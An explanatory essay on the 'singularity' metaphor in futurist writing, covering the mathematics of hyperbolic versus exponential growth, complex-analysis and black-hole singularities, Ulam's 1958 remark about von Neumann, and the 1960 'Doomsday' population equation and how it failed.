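# The singularity metaphor in futurist writing, and whether its proponents expected infinite growth

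## What is a singularity in mathematics and physics?

In futurist writing, the Singularity is a predicted break in human history, which most writers tie to the creation of machines more intelligent than people. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later predicted it for about 2045. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a function is undefined or not well-behaved, often because it grows without limit. People disagree about whether futurists meant to include this infinite growth when they borrowed the word. Some think the Singularity is a moment when progress, or its rate, becomes infinite, while others think it is a point past which nobody can forecast and involves nothing infinite. Distinguishing these readings requires two growth laws, two kinds of singularity from complex analysis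 and some facts about black holes.

### Growth that reaches infinity and growth that does not

Suppose a quantity x grows at a rate equal to its own size, so that x' = x, where x' is the rate of change of x over time t. If x starts at 1, then x = e^t, where e is about 2.718. This growth is exponential, meaning that its doubling time is constant. Here x doubles about every 0.69 units of time, whether it is going from 1 to 2 or from one billion to two billion.

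The polymer physicist Richard Jones, in *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, on the blog Soft Machines, gives the example of engineers who must make a device 20% better every year. As long as they succeed, the device doubles in quality about every 3.8 years, and after a century it is some 83 million times better, an absurd but finite figure. An exponential has a finite value at every date, so, as Jones points out, it has no singularity.

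If the rule is instead x' = x², a quantity twice as large grows four times as fast, so its percentage growth rate rises with its size. Under this rule 1/x falls by one per unit of time, so it reaches zero at a definite date T, and x grows without limit as that date approaches. The solution is x = 1/(T − t). This is called hyperbolic growth, and T is its finite-time singularity. If x is 1 at t = 0, then T is 1. The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter, and the next an eighth. Infinitely many doublings fit in before t = 1 because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to exactly 1.

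A quantity can have ever-shorter doubling times and still be finite at every date. One example is the double exponential, exp(exp t), in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. At any date t, e^t is finite, so e raised to that power is also finite. At t = 10 the result has 9,566 digits. The doubling times shrink too slowly for the quantity to reach infinity in a finite time. The hundredth doubling takes roughly a hundredth of a unit of time and the thousandth roughly a thousandth, and a sum of the form 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes any bound, so infinitely many doublings cannot fit into a finite time.

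The table shows when each kind of growth reaches a given size. All three start from 1 at t = 0, so the double exponential is divided by e.

| Size reached | Exponential, e^t | Double exponential, exp(exp t)/e | Hyperbolic, 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 1.12 | 0.875 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.33 | 0.9375 |
| 1,024 | 6.93 | 2.07 | 0.9990 |
| 1,048,576 | 13.86 | 2.70 | 0.999999 |
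| Infinity | never | never | 1 |

Jones writes on Soft Machines that a mathematical singularity requires the rate of change to rise without limit. That condition is necessary but not sufficient. As a reader points out in the comments, the percentage growth rate of the double exponential exp(exp t) rises without limit, yet the function is finite at every moment. Whether a quantity reaches infinity in finite time depends on how steeply its growth rate climbs with its size, and a small difference in steepness can be enough. The rule x' = x^1.01 looks almost exactly like exponential growth. Over its first twenty doublings, a millionfold increase, the percentage growth rate rises by only 15%. Yet a quantity that obeys it reaches infinity, at t = 100 if it starts from 1. Anyone fitting a curve to a noisy historical record could easily miss a difference of that size, or see one where none exists.

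The hyperbolic formula still produces numbers after time T, but they no longer describe the thing that was growing. At t = 2, for example, 1/(1 − t) equals −1, which makes no sense as the size of a population or an economy.

### Poles and essential singularities

The infinity in hyperbolic growth is a type of singularity called a pole. The general definition comes from complex analysis, which studies functions of a complex number z. Complex numbers fill a plane, so z can approach a point from any direction, not just from the left or right. If a function is well behaved everywhere near a point except at the point itself, the singularity there is one of three types, according to the definitions in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Essential singular point*. The singularity is removable if the function approaches a finite value. For example, (sin z)/z is undefined at 0 but approaches 1, so defining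 its value there as 1 removes the singularity. The singularity is a pole if the function's absolute value goes to infinity, and essential if the function approaches no limit, finite or infinite.

The function 1/z has a pole at 0. At any point 0.001 from zero its size is 1,000, and at any point 0.000001 from zero its size is a million. Poles are fairly tame singularities. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder notes in *What is a singularity?* (2014), on the blog Backreaction, that multiplying by a suitable power of the variable removes a pole. For example, z times 1/z is 1.

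The standard example of an essential singularity is exp(1/z) at z = 0. *Lecture 9* of a university course on complex variables (Ustinovskiy, 2019) follows the function as z approaches zero from two sides. From the right it grows without limit, reaching about 22,000 at z = 0.1 and a 44-digit number at z = 0.01. From the left it shrinks towards zero and is already down to 0.000045 at z = −0.1. Along the imaginary axis its size stays at exactly 1 while its value moves around a circle faster and faster. Multiplying by a power of z does not remove the singularity, because the series for exp(1/z), 1 + 1/z + 1/(2z²) + 1/(6z³) + …, has infinitely many negative powers of z.

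Two theorems describe how a function behaves near an essential singularity. By the Casorati–Weierstrass theorem, the function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number in any disc around the singularity, however small. Émile Picard's theorem, first published in 1879 according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Picard theorem*, is stronger. In any such disc, the function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception.

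For exp(1/z) the exception is 0. The function equals 5, for example, at z = 1/(1.609 + 2πik), where i is the square root of −1 and k is any whole number. The point for k = 1 is about 0.15 from zero, the point for k = 100 is about 0.0016 from zero, and larger values of k give points that are closer still. The function also equals −3, or a million, at points as close to zero as we like. Because it keeps returning to all these values near zero, it has no limit there, not even an infinite one.

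Hossenfelder's post on Backreaction uses the related function exp(−1/x) to connect essential singularities with prediction. Mathematicians often extend a function outwards from a single point with a Taylor series, which uses the function's value and all its derivatives there (its slope, the rate of change of its slope, and so on). As x falls to 0 from the positive side, exp(−1/x) and all its derivatives go to zero. The series is therefore zero everywhere, although the function is about 0.37 at x = 1. The prediction is wrong even though it uses complete information at the point and no infinity appears on the positive side. Hossenfelder describes the function as going neatly to zero, which is true only on that side; it goes to infinity as x approaches 0 from the negative side.

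### The centre of a black hole and its edge

Einstein's theory of general relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. A black hole is a region that nothing, not even light, can leave. Futurists have used two of its features as metaphors, though the two have little in common physically.

The singularity is at the centre of the black hole. Measures of spacetime curvature increase without bound as one approaches it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009). Curvature shows up as tidal force, the difference between the pull on your feet and on your head. That difference is negligible on Earth but can grow without limit near the singularity.

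The event horizon is the boundary of a black hole. No signal from inside it reaches an outside observer. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the horizon lies about three kilometres from the centre. An astronaut who falls through it notices nothing unusual, and no measurement made on the spot could reveal it. Matter at the horizon need not be dense. A ball of ordinary water with a couple of hundred million times the Sun's mass would lie inside its own horizon. Distant observers, however, see something strange. If the astronaut flashes a light with every tick of a watch, they receive the flashes at longer and longer intervals, and the astronaut seems to them to freeze just above the horizon and fade.

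Some quantities in the equations go to infinity at the horizon, which Hossenfelder recalls on Backreaction confused many people in the mid-20th century. Physicists then worked out that those quantities did not correspond to anything observable. An observer who stays outside the horizon cannot see in, but one who jumps in will see the inside before dying.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely accepted criterion for a singularity in physics is an incomplete path, meaning a route through spacetime that ends after a finite time on the traveller's own clock and cannot be extended. Roger Penrose, Stephen Hawking and Robert Geroch used this criterion in the 1960s to prove that singularities are unavoidable under physically reasonable conditions. The criterion does not require any quantity to become infinite. At the centre of an ordinary black hole, paths end and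 curvature also grows without limit, but no known kind of runaway curvature is either necessary or sufficient for a path to end this way.

### Infinity as a sign of a failed model

When a theory yields an infinity, physicists tend to conclude that the theory is flawed. The astrophysicist Piet Hut gives an early example in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017). The first model of the atom to include a nucleus had electrons orbiting it as planets orbit the Sun. According to the physics of the day, these electrons would radiate away energy and spiral into the nucleus in far less than a second, where the distance would be zero and the attraction infinite. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, and over a few decades they replaced it with quantum theory.

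Jones's example on Soft Machines is more instructive, because we know exactly what physical structure underlies the infinity. Sam Edwards, who had learnt quantum field theory under Julian Schwinger, applied the same mathematics to polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics. He treated a polymer as a worm that is wiggly at every scale, however small. The theory works very well for anything larger than an atom, but it produces infinities that no real molecule has.

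One example uses the polymer model in *Flory theory for Polymers* (2013), a chain of N links, each of length b, pointing in random directions. On average, the square of the distance between the chain's ends is N × b², so a chain of 10,000 links, each a nanometre long, forms a coil about 100 nanometres across. The chain becomes a continuous curve if the links shrink towards zero length while N × b² stays fixed, which keeps the coil the same size. Each time b halves, the number of links must quadruple, so the chain's total length, N × b, doubles. In the limit, the chain is infinitely long but still fits in a coil about 100 nanometres across.

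No polymer is infinitely long. The infinity comes from letting the links shrink without limit, whereas real links can't be smaller than atoms. Jones quotes Edwards as saying, "I know there are atoms down there, but I don't care". The theory still worked for the questions Edwards was asking, and the infinity marked the scale at which a theory that included atoms was needed instead.

Jones suspects that the infinities of particle physics and of black holes mark a similar boundary, but nobody has yet found what lies beyond it. Crowther and De Haro (2021), in *Four Attitudes Towards Singularities*, point out that the analogy is incomplete. The small-scale cut-off for ordinary matter corresponds to something real, because matter consists of atoms, but there is no experimental evidence that spacetime is similarly grainy.

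One argument against trusting the infinities in general relativity does not assume that spacetime is made of atoms. Einstein's equations may be only the first term of a longer series, whose next term involves the square of the curvature multiplied by the square of some very small length. The theory allows such terms, and they would be too small to matter wherever anyone has tested gravity. But they grow faster than the first term as curvature rises. At some enormous but finite curvature they become as large as the first term, so the original equations stop being a good approximation before they reach the infinity they predict. Crowther and De Haro regard this as a main reason why physicists talk of the "breakdown" of general relativity.

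Crowther and De Haro call this the usual view in physics, but two polls offer only indirect evidence of how common it is, because neither asked whether general relativity fails at the centre of a black hole. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025) asked participants at a black-hole conference what happens to matter that falls in. Of the 77 who gave a single answer, 29% chose "crushed into a singularity", while 38% chose one of three alternatives: the matter bounces back into our universe, bounces into another one, or becomes a "fuzzball", a proposed quantum object. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026), a much larger online poll with 1,675 respondents, found 40.5% for the singularity, the most popular answer but not a majority. Some who chose "singularity" may also have meant it loosely, since Hut says physicists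 use the word as shorthand for an inner core that a better theory will describe without infinities.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some physicists and philosophers dissent and accept the singularities that general relativity predicts as a surprising but consistent feature of the world. Many others hope that quantum effects will smooth out the singularity at the centre, but Wall's 2013 work raises serious problems for that hope.

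Rejecting an infinity can mean rejecting more or less of the original prediction. Physicists had to reject nearly all of it for the atom, since electrons do not spiral into the nucleus at all. They would have to reject much less for a black hole. Hossenfelder expects quantum gravity to remove the central singularity, but she argues on Backreaction that the object would still be a black hole, because the horizon is what defines one.

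## What did von Neumann and Ulam mean by an "essential singularity" in history?

Futurists usually trace their use of "singularity" to one sentence in an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who pioneered game theory and the modern computer. After he died in February 1957, the American Mathematical Society asked his friend Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-born mathematician at the Los Alamos laboratory, for an account of his life and work. On the fifth page of *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. He writes that this "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

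The wording is Ulam's. Just before this sentence, he quotes von Neumann in quotation marks on the worry that people may one day lose interest in science. The singularity sentence has no quotation marks or date, and Ulam does not say which of them brought up the word. He writes only that progress gives the appearance of approaching a singularity. He does not mention intelligent machines here, although von Neumann spent much of his last decade on computers and the theory of automata, which Ulam covers elsewhere in the obituary.

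Some later writers dropped these qualifications. Vinge correctly gave the sentence as Ulam's paraphrase, as Ptak (2014) notes. But *Forbes* printed a version of it as von Neumann's own words from 1958, a year after his death. Smith points out this error in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*. Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* says von Neumann spoke of a "looming event horizon", though there is no mention of a horizon in Ulam's sentence.

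### The case for a technical meaning

Hossenfelder argues on Backreaction that "essential" is a mathematical term here, though readers can easily mistake it for a filler word. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no single value, finite or infinite. She infers from the context that von Neumann meant a breakdown of predictability. A series expansion fails at such a point, so in her words "you don't know what happens next".

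Her example, exp(−1/x), goes to zero only as x approaches 0 from the right. If x stands for time, people approach 0 from the left, where the function diverges. Her example therefore describes a history of runaway growth up to time 0, followed by a restart from zero.

The approach becomes quiet again, as she describes, if we change the function slightly, making it zero up to time 0 and exp(−1/x) afterwards. A forecaster with perfect knowledge of the past up to time 0 would then predict zero for ever, and would be wrong immediately. But this fits Ulam's sentence badly, because the conversation was about acceleration and nothing accelerates before time 0.

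A quantity with an essential singularity at a critical date T need not grow to infinity as T approaches. The functions exp(1/(T − t)), exp(−1/(T − t)) and sin(1/(T − t)) all have an essential singularity at T, but as t approaches T from below, the first rises to infinity, the second falls to zero, and the third swings between −1 and 1 faster and faster. "Ever accelerating progress" fits the first function most naturally, though the swings of the third also accelerate. So even a reader who takes "essential singularity" in its strict sense cannot tell from the phrase alone whether Ulam had infinite growth in mind.

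A passage on the next page of the obituary gives Hossenfelder's reading some support that she does not mention. Ulam writes that von Neumann's detailed knowledge of history shaped his views of the future "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation, another term from complex analysis, means extending a function beyond the region where it is known, in the only way that keeps it differentiable.

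The series 1 + z + z² + z³ + … adds up to 1/(1 − z) as long as the size of z is less than 1. At z = 0.5 the sum is 2. At z = 2 the terms are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the series has no finite sum, but the formula 1/(1 − z) still gives −1. Analytic continuation is the procedure for getting from the series to that value. The pole at z = 1 keeps the original series from converging any farther out, so mathematicians go around the pole with a chain of overlapping series that passes through the complex numbers on one side or the other.

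A forecaster cannot go around a singularity in this way, because time runs along a line and a singularity on that line blocks the extension from past to future. If von Neumann forecast by continuing the known function of history, a singularity would make his method fail, and the two remarks, a page apart, fit together well.

The fit does not depend on the word "essential", though. Hossenfelder treats the inability to extend a series through a singularity as characteristic of essential singularities, but it is also true of poles. Multiplying the function by a suitable power removes a pole but not an essential singularity. A mathematician describing a break that no adjustment of the forecast could get past would therefore have had a reason to choose the stronger term.

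### The case for a casual one

Ulam may have meant much less, since "essential" in ordinary English means fundamental, and "some essential singularity" could be a real break as opposed to an apparent one. He also doesn't mention prediction in this sentence. He writes that human affairs "could not continue" as we know them, which is a claim about how people will live and only by implication about what anyone can foresee.

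Von Neumann also knew other kinds of singularities. According to Ulam, he worked on shock waves from the beginning of the Second World War. In the simplest equation for a shock, faster fluid catches up with slower fluid ahead of it, and the velocity profile steepens. If the steepest slope is −1 at the start, it is −1/(1 − t) at time t and becomes infinite at t = 1, though the velocity never exceeds its starting maximum. The smooth solution ends at t = 1, but the fluid keeps moving, and physicists need an extra rule to describe its motion after that. This would be a good metaphor for affairs that cannot continue "as we know them", but it is unrelated to essential singularities in the technical sense, and there is no evidence that either man had it in mind.

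The drafting history helps a little. Ulam sent a first draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer at the Institute for Advanced Study, where von Neumann had been a professor (letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958). In his covering letter of 30 December 1957, Ulam called the draft "written in haste" and "still uncorrected". Oppenheimer answered ten days later that he would not change a word. The draft already contains the singularity sentence exactly as the *Bulletin* later printed it. The remark about forecasting differs slightly, with "analytic prolongation" in the draft and the standard English term, "analytic continuation", in the printed version.

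The phrase "essential singularity" came from a hurried first draft, which makes a careful choice between types of singularity less likely. But someone later corrected a term from complex analysis in the neighbouring passage and left "essential singularity" unchanged. The article was also written for readers who would know the phrase's technical meaning.

Between the two remarks, Ulam mentions that von Neumann liked to make ironical "comments on historical or social phenomena with a mathematician's formulation". They often amused only other mathematicians. "Essential singularity" was most likely an image of this sort, which both men would have recognised as mathematical but would not have defended as a theorem. If so, it makes little sense to ask which function they had in mind.

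### What von Neumann feared

Von Neumann's own writing is a better guide to what he and Ulam discussed than the phrase "essential singularity" is. In 1955 *Fortune* magazine asked prominent Americans to imagine the country in 1980 for a series called "The Fabulous Future". Von Neumann's essay, *Can we survive technology?* (1955), did not share the series' cheerful tone, as the mathematician Ellenberg notes in *The Prophet of the Atomic Age* (2025). It opens with the claim that the whole globe is in a "rapidly maturing crisis".

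Von Neumann argued that cheaper energy, better control and quicker communications had each made the others more effective. Because human reaction times and habits fix how long most things take, people had used these gains to carry out larger operations over larger areas in the same time. For a century and a half this expansion had worked as a safety factor, because there was always more room to absorb the tensions that technology created. By 1955 the room was running out. He wrote that even the larger countries of continental Western Europe had been too small to defend themselves in 1940, and that nuclear weapons would soon leave existing nations as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900.

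Von Neumann was concerned about the climate as well as war. He thought that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and that five eruptions the size of Krakatoa's in 1883 would probably have cooled it by six. For comparison, the last ice age was only fifteen degrees colder than the present. He expected people to be able to change the climate deliberately within a few decades, for example by spreading a thin layer of coloured matter over ice to make it absorb more sunlight and melt. One country's measures could then alter another's weather a quarter of the way around the globe, and the same knowledge would enable "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined".

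The essay contains both ideas in Ulam's sentence, accelerating technology and an end to the existing order, and connects them without requiring infinite progress. The limit is the size of the Earth, and von Neumann says that it is not a limit "on technological progress as such". Suppose the area that a typical operation affects doubles every ten years and is now an eighth of the globe. It will be the whole globe in thirty years, so the crisis comes at a definite date even though the growth is only exponential.

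Von Neumann called progress "explosive", but the only growth rate he gave in figures was exponential. In *Defense in Atomic War*, a talk from the same period, he estimated that the overall capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, an increase of about a thousandfold in ten years. The *Fortune* essay describes computers as tools for running factories and for planning, and does not suggest that they might outthink people.

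On prediction, the essay partly supports Hossenfelder's reading. Von Neumann wrote that "nobody can say" when or how the crisis would end. But he did forecast technology itself. He thought that energy might be free within a few decades, and that scientists would soon know enough about the atmosphere to calculate the effects of intervening in it. He considered society's response unpredictable, because even smaller technological changes had transformed politics in ways that most first guesses got wrong. That kind of uncertainty has always existed, rather than beginning at a particular date as it would with a singularity.

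Von Neumann was also more hopeful than "could not continue" suggests. He argued that banning dangerous technologies would fail because useful and harmful techniques are too closely connected, and that "for progress there is no cure". But he thought humanity had come through similar tests before and might do so again if it developed new political forms. The affairs that could not continue "as we know them" may therefore have been the affairs of separate nations that settle disputes by war. This is an inference from the essay, since the conversation Ulam reported is undated and may have been about something else.

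### Maxwell's singular points

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had applied the mathematical word to human affairs more than eighty years before Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. In an essay on determinism and free will, which he read in Cambridge on 11 February 1873, Maxwell asked whether the progress of physics favours determinism. He argued that it need not, because physics contains unstable states, in which a tiny difference now makes a large difference later. Nobody measures anything perfectly, so prediction fails in such states even if every event has a cause.

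Maxwell's technical example, in the full text that Lewis Campbell and William Garnett print in *The Life of James Clerk Maxwell*, comes from optics. When a ray of light passes through certain crystals, a slight change in its direction normally has only a slight effect on the direction in which it emerges, but close to either of two special axes the effect is large. Maxwell calls this "a singularity in the properties of the ray-axis", and expects more complicated systems to have many more singularities. His other examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside, a spark that sets fire to a forest and "the little word which sets the world a fighting".

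None of these involves an infinite quantity. In modern terms, while a rock is close to its balance point, a small error in its measured position grows roughly exponentially. If the error grows as e^t, predicting the rock's motion for ten more units of time requires a measurement about 22,000 times as precise. The forecast soon becomes useless, although the error stays finite. In The Latecomer's *fifty years of chaos*, James Yorke, one of the founders of chaos theory, says Maxwell was probably the first person to understand this kind of sensitivity, though one of the lines he attributes to Maxwell is really Henri Poincaré's.

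A person's life has many of Maxwell's singular points, and he thought that all great human achievements depended on making use of them. But they are "by their very nature isolated" and take up no appreciable part of a life, so he believed that people could still predict the behaviour of crowds from statistics, and that of individuals of settled character from their habits. Ulam wrote of one singularity for the whole of humanity, after which familiar conditions would not return. His account of the conversation does not refer to Maxwell, and there is no evidence that he or von Neumann took the word from Maxwell.

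## Did the 1960 "Doomsday" equation really predict an infinite population in 2026?

Mathematically, the equation did predict an infinite population in 2026, but von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) offered it as a warning about population growth, and the best evidence is that they never expected it to come true. *Doomsday* appeared in *Science* two years after Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. The paper's full title gives the date as Friday 13 November 2026, when, according to the subtitle, human population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the ...". Von Foerster and his students call the date a "singularity" only in the mathematical sense, whereas Ulam had used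 the word for a break in history.

### How the equation works

The derivation starts from the rule that any population of N individuals changes at a rate αN, where α is births minus deaths per individual per year. If α is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists usually assume that α falls as a population grows, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier for predators to find. For example, fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly at first, and then their number levels off.

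Von Foerster and his students suggested that people might behave in the opposite way, because they can communicate. Animals that cannot cooperate play a game against one another. People form coalitions, and in the extreme case a whole population acts as one player in a game against nature. More people could then make the coalition more effective, so that α rises with N. The authors wrote this as α = aN^(1/k), where a and k are constants to be found from the data, which makes the growth equation

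dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k).

If k were very large, 1/k would be close to zero and growth would be almost exponential. If k is 1, the equation has the same form as x' = x², the simplest case of hyperbolic growth. For any positive k, the solution is N = K/(T − t)^k, where K is another constant and T is the date when N becomes infinite.

The authors found 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the values of T, K and k that fitted them best. They got T = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, K = 179 billion, and k = 0.990, give or take 0.009. The fitted formula is therefore

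N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

and the estimates typically deviate from it by about 7%.

With k rounded to 1, every additional billion people adds about 0.56 percentage points to the annual growth rate, so a population of three billion would grow by 1.7% a year and one of six billion by 3.4%. The doubling time is always about half the time left before T, which was 33 years in mid-1960 and a little over five years in mid-2016. The paper prints this fraction as 0.445, apparently by mistake, since its own general formula gives 0.503. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts the doubling time in 1960 at about 30 years, possibly because of the printed value.

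In the middle of 2000, 26.37 years remained until the equation's 2026 date. Raising 26.37 to the power 0.99 gives 25.5, and dividing 179 billion by 25.5 gives a population of 7.0 billion. The table repeats this calculation for other years and compares the results with United Nations estimates.

| Middle of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
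| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

Most of the formula's absurd results come at the end. It gives a population of one person per square metre of the Earth's land, including deserts and ice sheets, only about eleven hours before the predicted population becomes infinite.

### The joke and the argument

The year 2026 came from the fit, but the day was a joke. The fitted date, 2026.87, falls in the middle of November, but the margin of error runs from spring 2021 to spring 2032. According to a *Science* news report quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), *The New York Times* reported at the time that von Foerster had looked near the centre of this range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth. 13 November was also his birthday.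 "It was a joke", the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

Other parts of the paper are just as playful. The authors calculate that Charlemagne would have predicted doomsday to within 300 years using the population figures he could have had, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. They also run the formula backwards and find that a lone "Adam" lived about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers then put the age of the universe at about 24 billion years. They explain that the formula assumes people who communicate, which loses its meaning in the distant past. They give no such warning about the future, and write that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years".

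Von Foerster and his students were more serious about food. In 1960 many people feared that population would outgrow the food supply, as the economist Thomas Malthus had argued in 1798. Von Foerster and his students thought history counted against this. Population had stayed close to a smooth curve for two thousand years, through several technological revolutions, so they reasoned that people had always found ways to feed their growing numbers and would continue to do so for at least three more generations. This reasoning led to the paper's most famous line, that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". The historian MacEachern (2026), researching *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found an early draft in von Foerster's papers that had them "choke" instead.

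If hunger would not stop population growth, people would have to stop it themselves. The last part of the paper calls for a "peoplo-stat", which would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, it would have to control births. The authors estimate that the birth rate would have to fall by about half, to an average of slightly more than two children per family. They mention heavier taxes on larger families, which others had suggested. They also mention emigration into space, and their only regret about it is that the emigrants could not be allowed back.

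The authors proposed a way to prevent the outcome, so they did not think it inevitable, but they may still have thought an infinite population possible if nobody acted. The clearest evidence from the time is TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, which reported in 1960 that von Foerster "does not really believe" humanity will breed itself to infinity in 66 years. According to the magazine, he used the equation as an attention-getting way to show that any population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble. This is a reporter's paraphrase, but it fits the recollection of the complexity scientist Luis Rocha, who later discussed the paper with him. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) describes the paper as tongue-in-cheek and says it was meant to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that adapts, and to persuade people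 to limit population growth before the planet's finite resources limited it.

Von Foerster made the joke hard to recognise. He had trained as a magician in Austria and, in MacEachern's words, "never broke character" in public. *Science* printed two batches of letters about the paper in 1961 and a further letter from the three authors, *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*, in 1962. Demographers usually call a calculation from stated assumptions a projection and a claim about what will happen a forecast. The subtitle of the 1960 paper is a projection, while the remark about predicting doomsday to within ten years reads like a forecast. Von Foerster himself once mistook a joking letter for criticism and wrote a withering reply. He learnt of his mistake at the last moment and had to rewrite the reply before it went to press.

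His private correspondence suggests that his concern about births was real. In November 1960 a woman in Nova Scotia wrote to him about women, including herself, who were forced to bear children they did not want, and asked him to help change the law. He replied that he agreed with everything she said and promised to use what influence he had. MacEachern points out that the paper leaves open whether he had voluntary birth control or coercion in mind.

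### How long the formula held

Demographers criticized the forecast. The public health expert Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Another objection was that a population cannot double in less time than a pregnancy takes, but the formula's doubling time drops below nine months in spring 2025. The biological limit is even stricter, because women aged 15 to 49 make up about a quarter of humanity. Even if each of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by only about 25% a year. The formula passes that rate late in 2022, so it had to fail before its singularity, whatever people decided about family size.

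This objection applies only to the formula's last few years, not to the decades before. Dorn was wrong for more than thirty years, because population ran ahead of the curve. The mathematician James Serrin returned to the equation in *Science* in 1975, and the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby did so in 1987. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists their titles as *Is "Doomsday" on Target?* and *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Population was indeed ahead in 1987, at about 5.1 billion compared with the formula's 4.7 billion. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that it was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the paper and the predicted date. The curve overtook the actual population at about that time, and the gap then widened quickly.

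The change had begun earlier, in the growth rate. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, when the formula predicted only about 1.6%. By the mid-1970s actual growth had slowed to less than 2% and the formula's rate had risen to about the same figure. After that the two rates diverged, but population was by then larger than the formula predicted, and the formula's total took almost twenty more years to catch up. Anyone who checked only the total could therefore have thought the formula was working until the early 1990s, long after its central assumption, that more people means faster growth, had stopped being true.

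In 1966 the scientist Robert White-Stevens also chose 13 November 2026 as doomsday, but for a population of 50 billion rather than an infinite one, according to Press' *'Doomsday'* (1966), a New Zealand newspaper report. He said present trends would lead to that number, but they would not have. Going from 3.4 billion to 50 billion in sixty years would require growth of about 4.5% a year, more than twice the highest rate ever recorded for the world population.

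The day passed three weeks ago, with about 8.3 billion people alive and the population growing by a little over 0.8% a year. That growth rate refutes the fit, though the date alone does not, because the fit's margin of error extends to 2032. For the population to become infinite in spring 2032, it would already have to be growing by about 18% a year.

Cohen's explanation to Gibbs was that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation, but the paper ends by urging people to have fewer children. MacEachern writes in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) that the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, and women have about 2.2 children on average. The 1960 paper had called for a cut of about half, to slightly more than two children. Population is still growing mainly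 because the large generations born earlier are now having children, even if each couple has few.

The link between living standards and population growth broke down in the late twentieth century. "Doomsday" argued that α "reflects in a sense the living standard", so a larger and better organised population would live better and grow faster. That was reasonable for most of history, since better-fed people had more surviving children. But α then fell while living standards kept rising in most of the world. Prosperity, schooling and contraception led people to want fewer children and allowed them to have fewer.

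### When growth was hyperbolic

The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, tested the equation on population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N instead of N, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that slopes down to zero at T. A bend in this line is easier to see than the same change on an ordinary population graph.

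Yakovenko finds that no single hyperbola fits the whole history of population growth. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years. It then sped up gradually until around 1700, when the number of people added each year abruptly rose to roughly four times its previous level. From 1700 to 2000, the population closely follows a hyperbola with a singularity in 2030, near the 1960 equation's date of 2026. After 2000, the curve for 1/N, where N is the population, bends away from zero.

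On these data, the remark about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I is wrong. The curve that fits the period before 1700 has its singularity in 3130, so a forecaster at Elizabeth's court would have been off by about 1,100 years, not 110. The comparison is not exact, because the early figures in both studies are rough estimates for times when hardly anyone counted people. But the predicted dates differ by about a thousand years, so the 1960 paper's claim that population growth headed steadily toward one doomsday for two millennia depends heavily on whose estimates one uses.

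Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. In support, he shows that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. We would expect this if fuel allowed population to grow, but also if larger populations burned more fuel. His equations include both effects, each reinforcing the other, and we cannot tell from the data how strong each one was.

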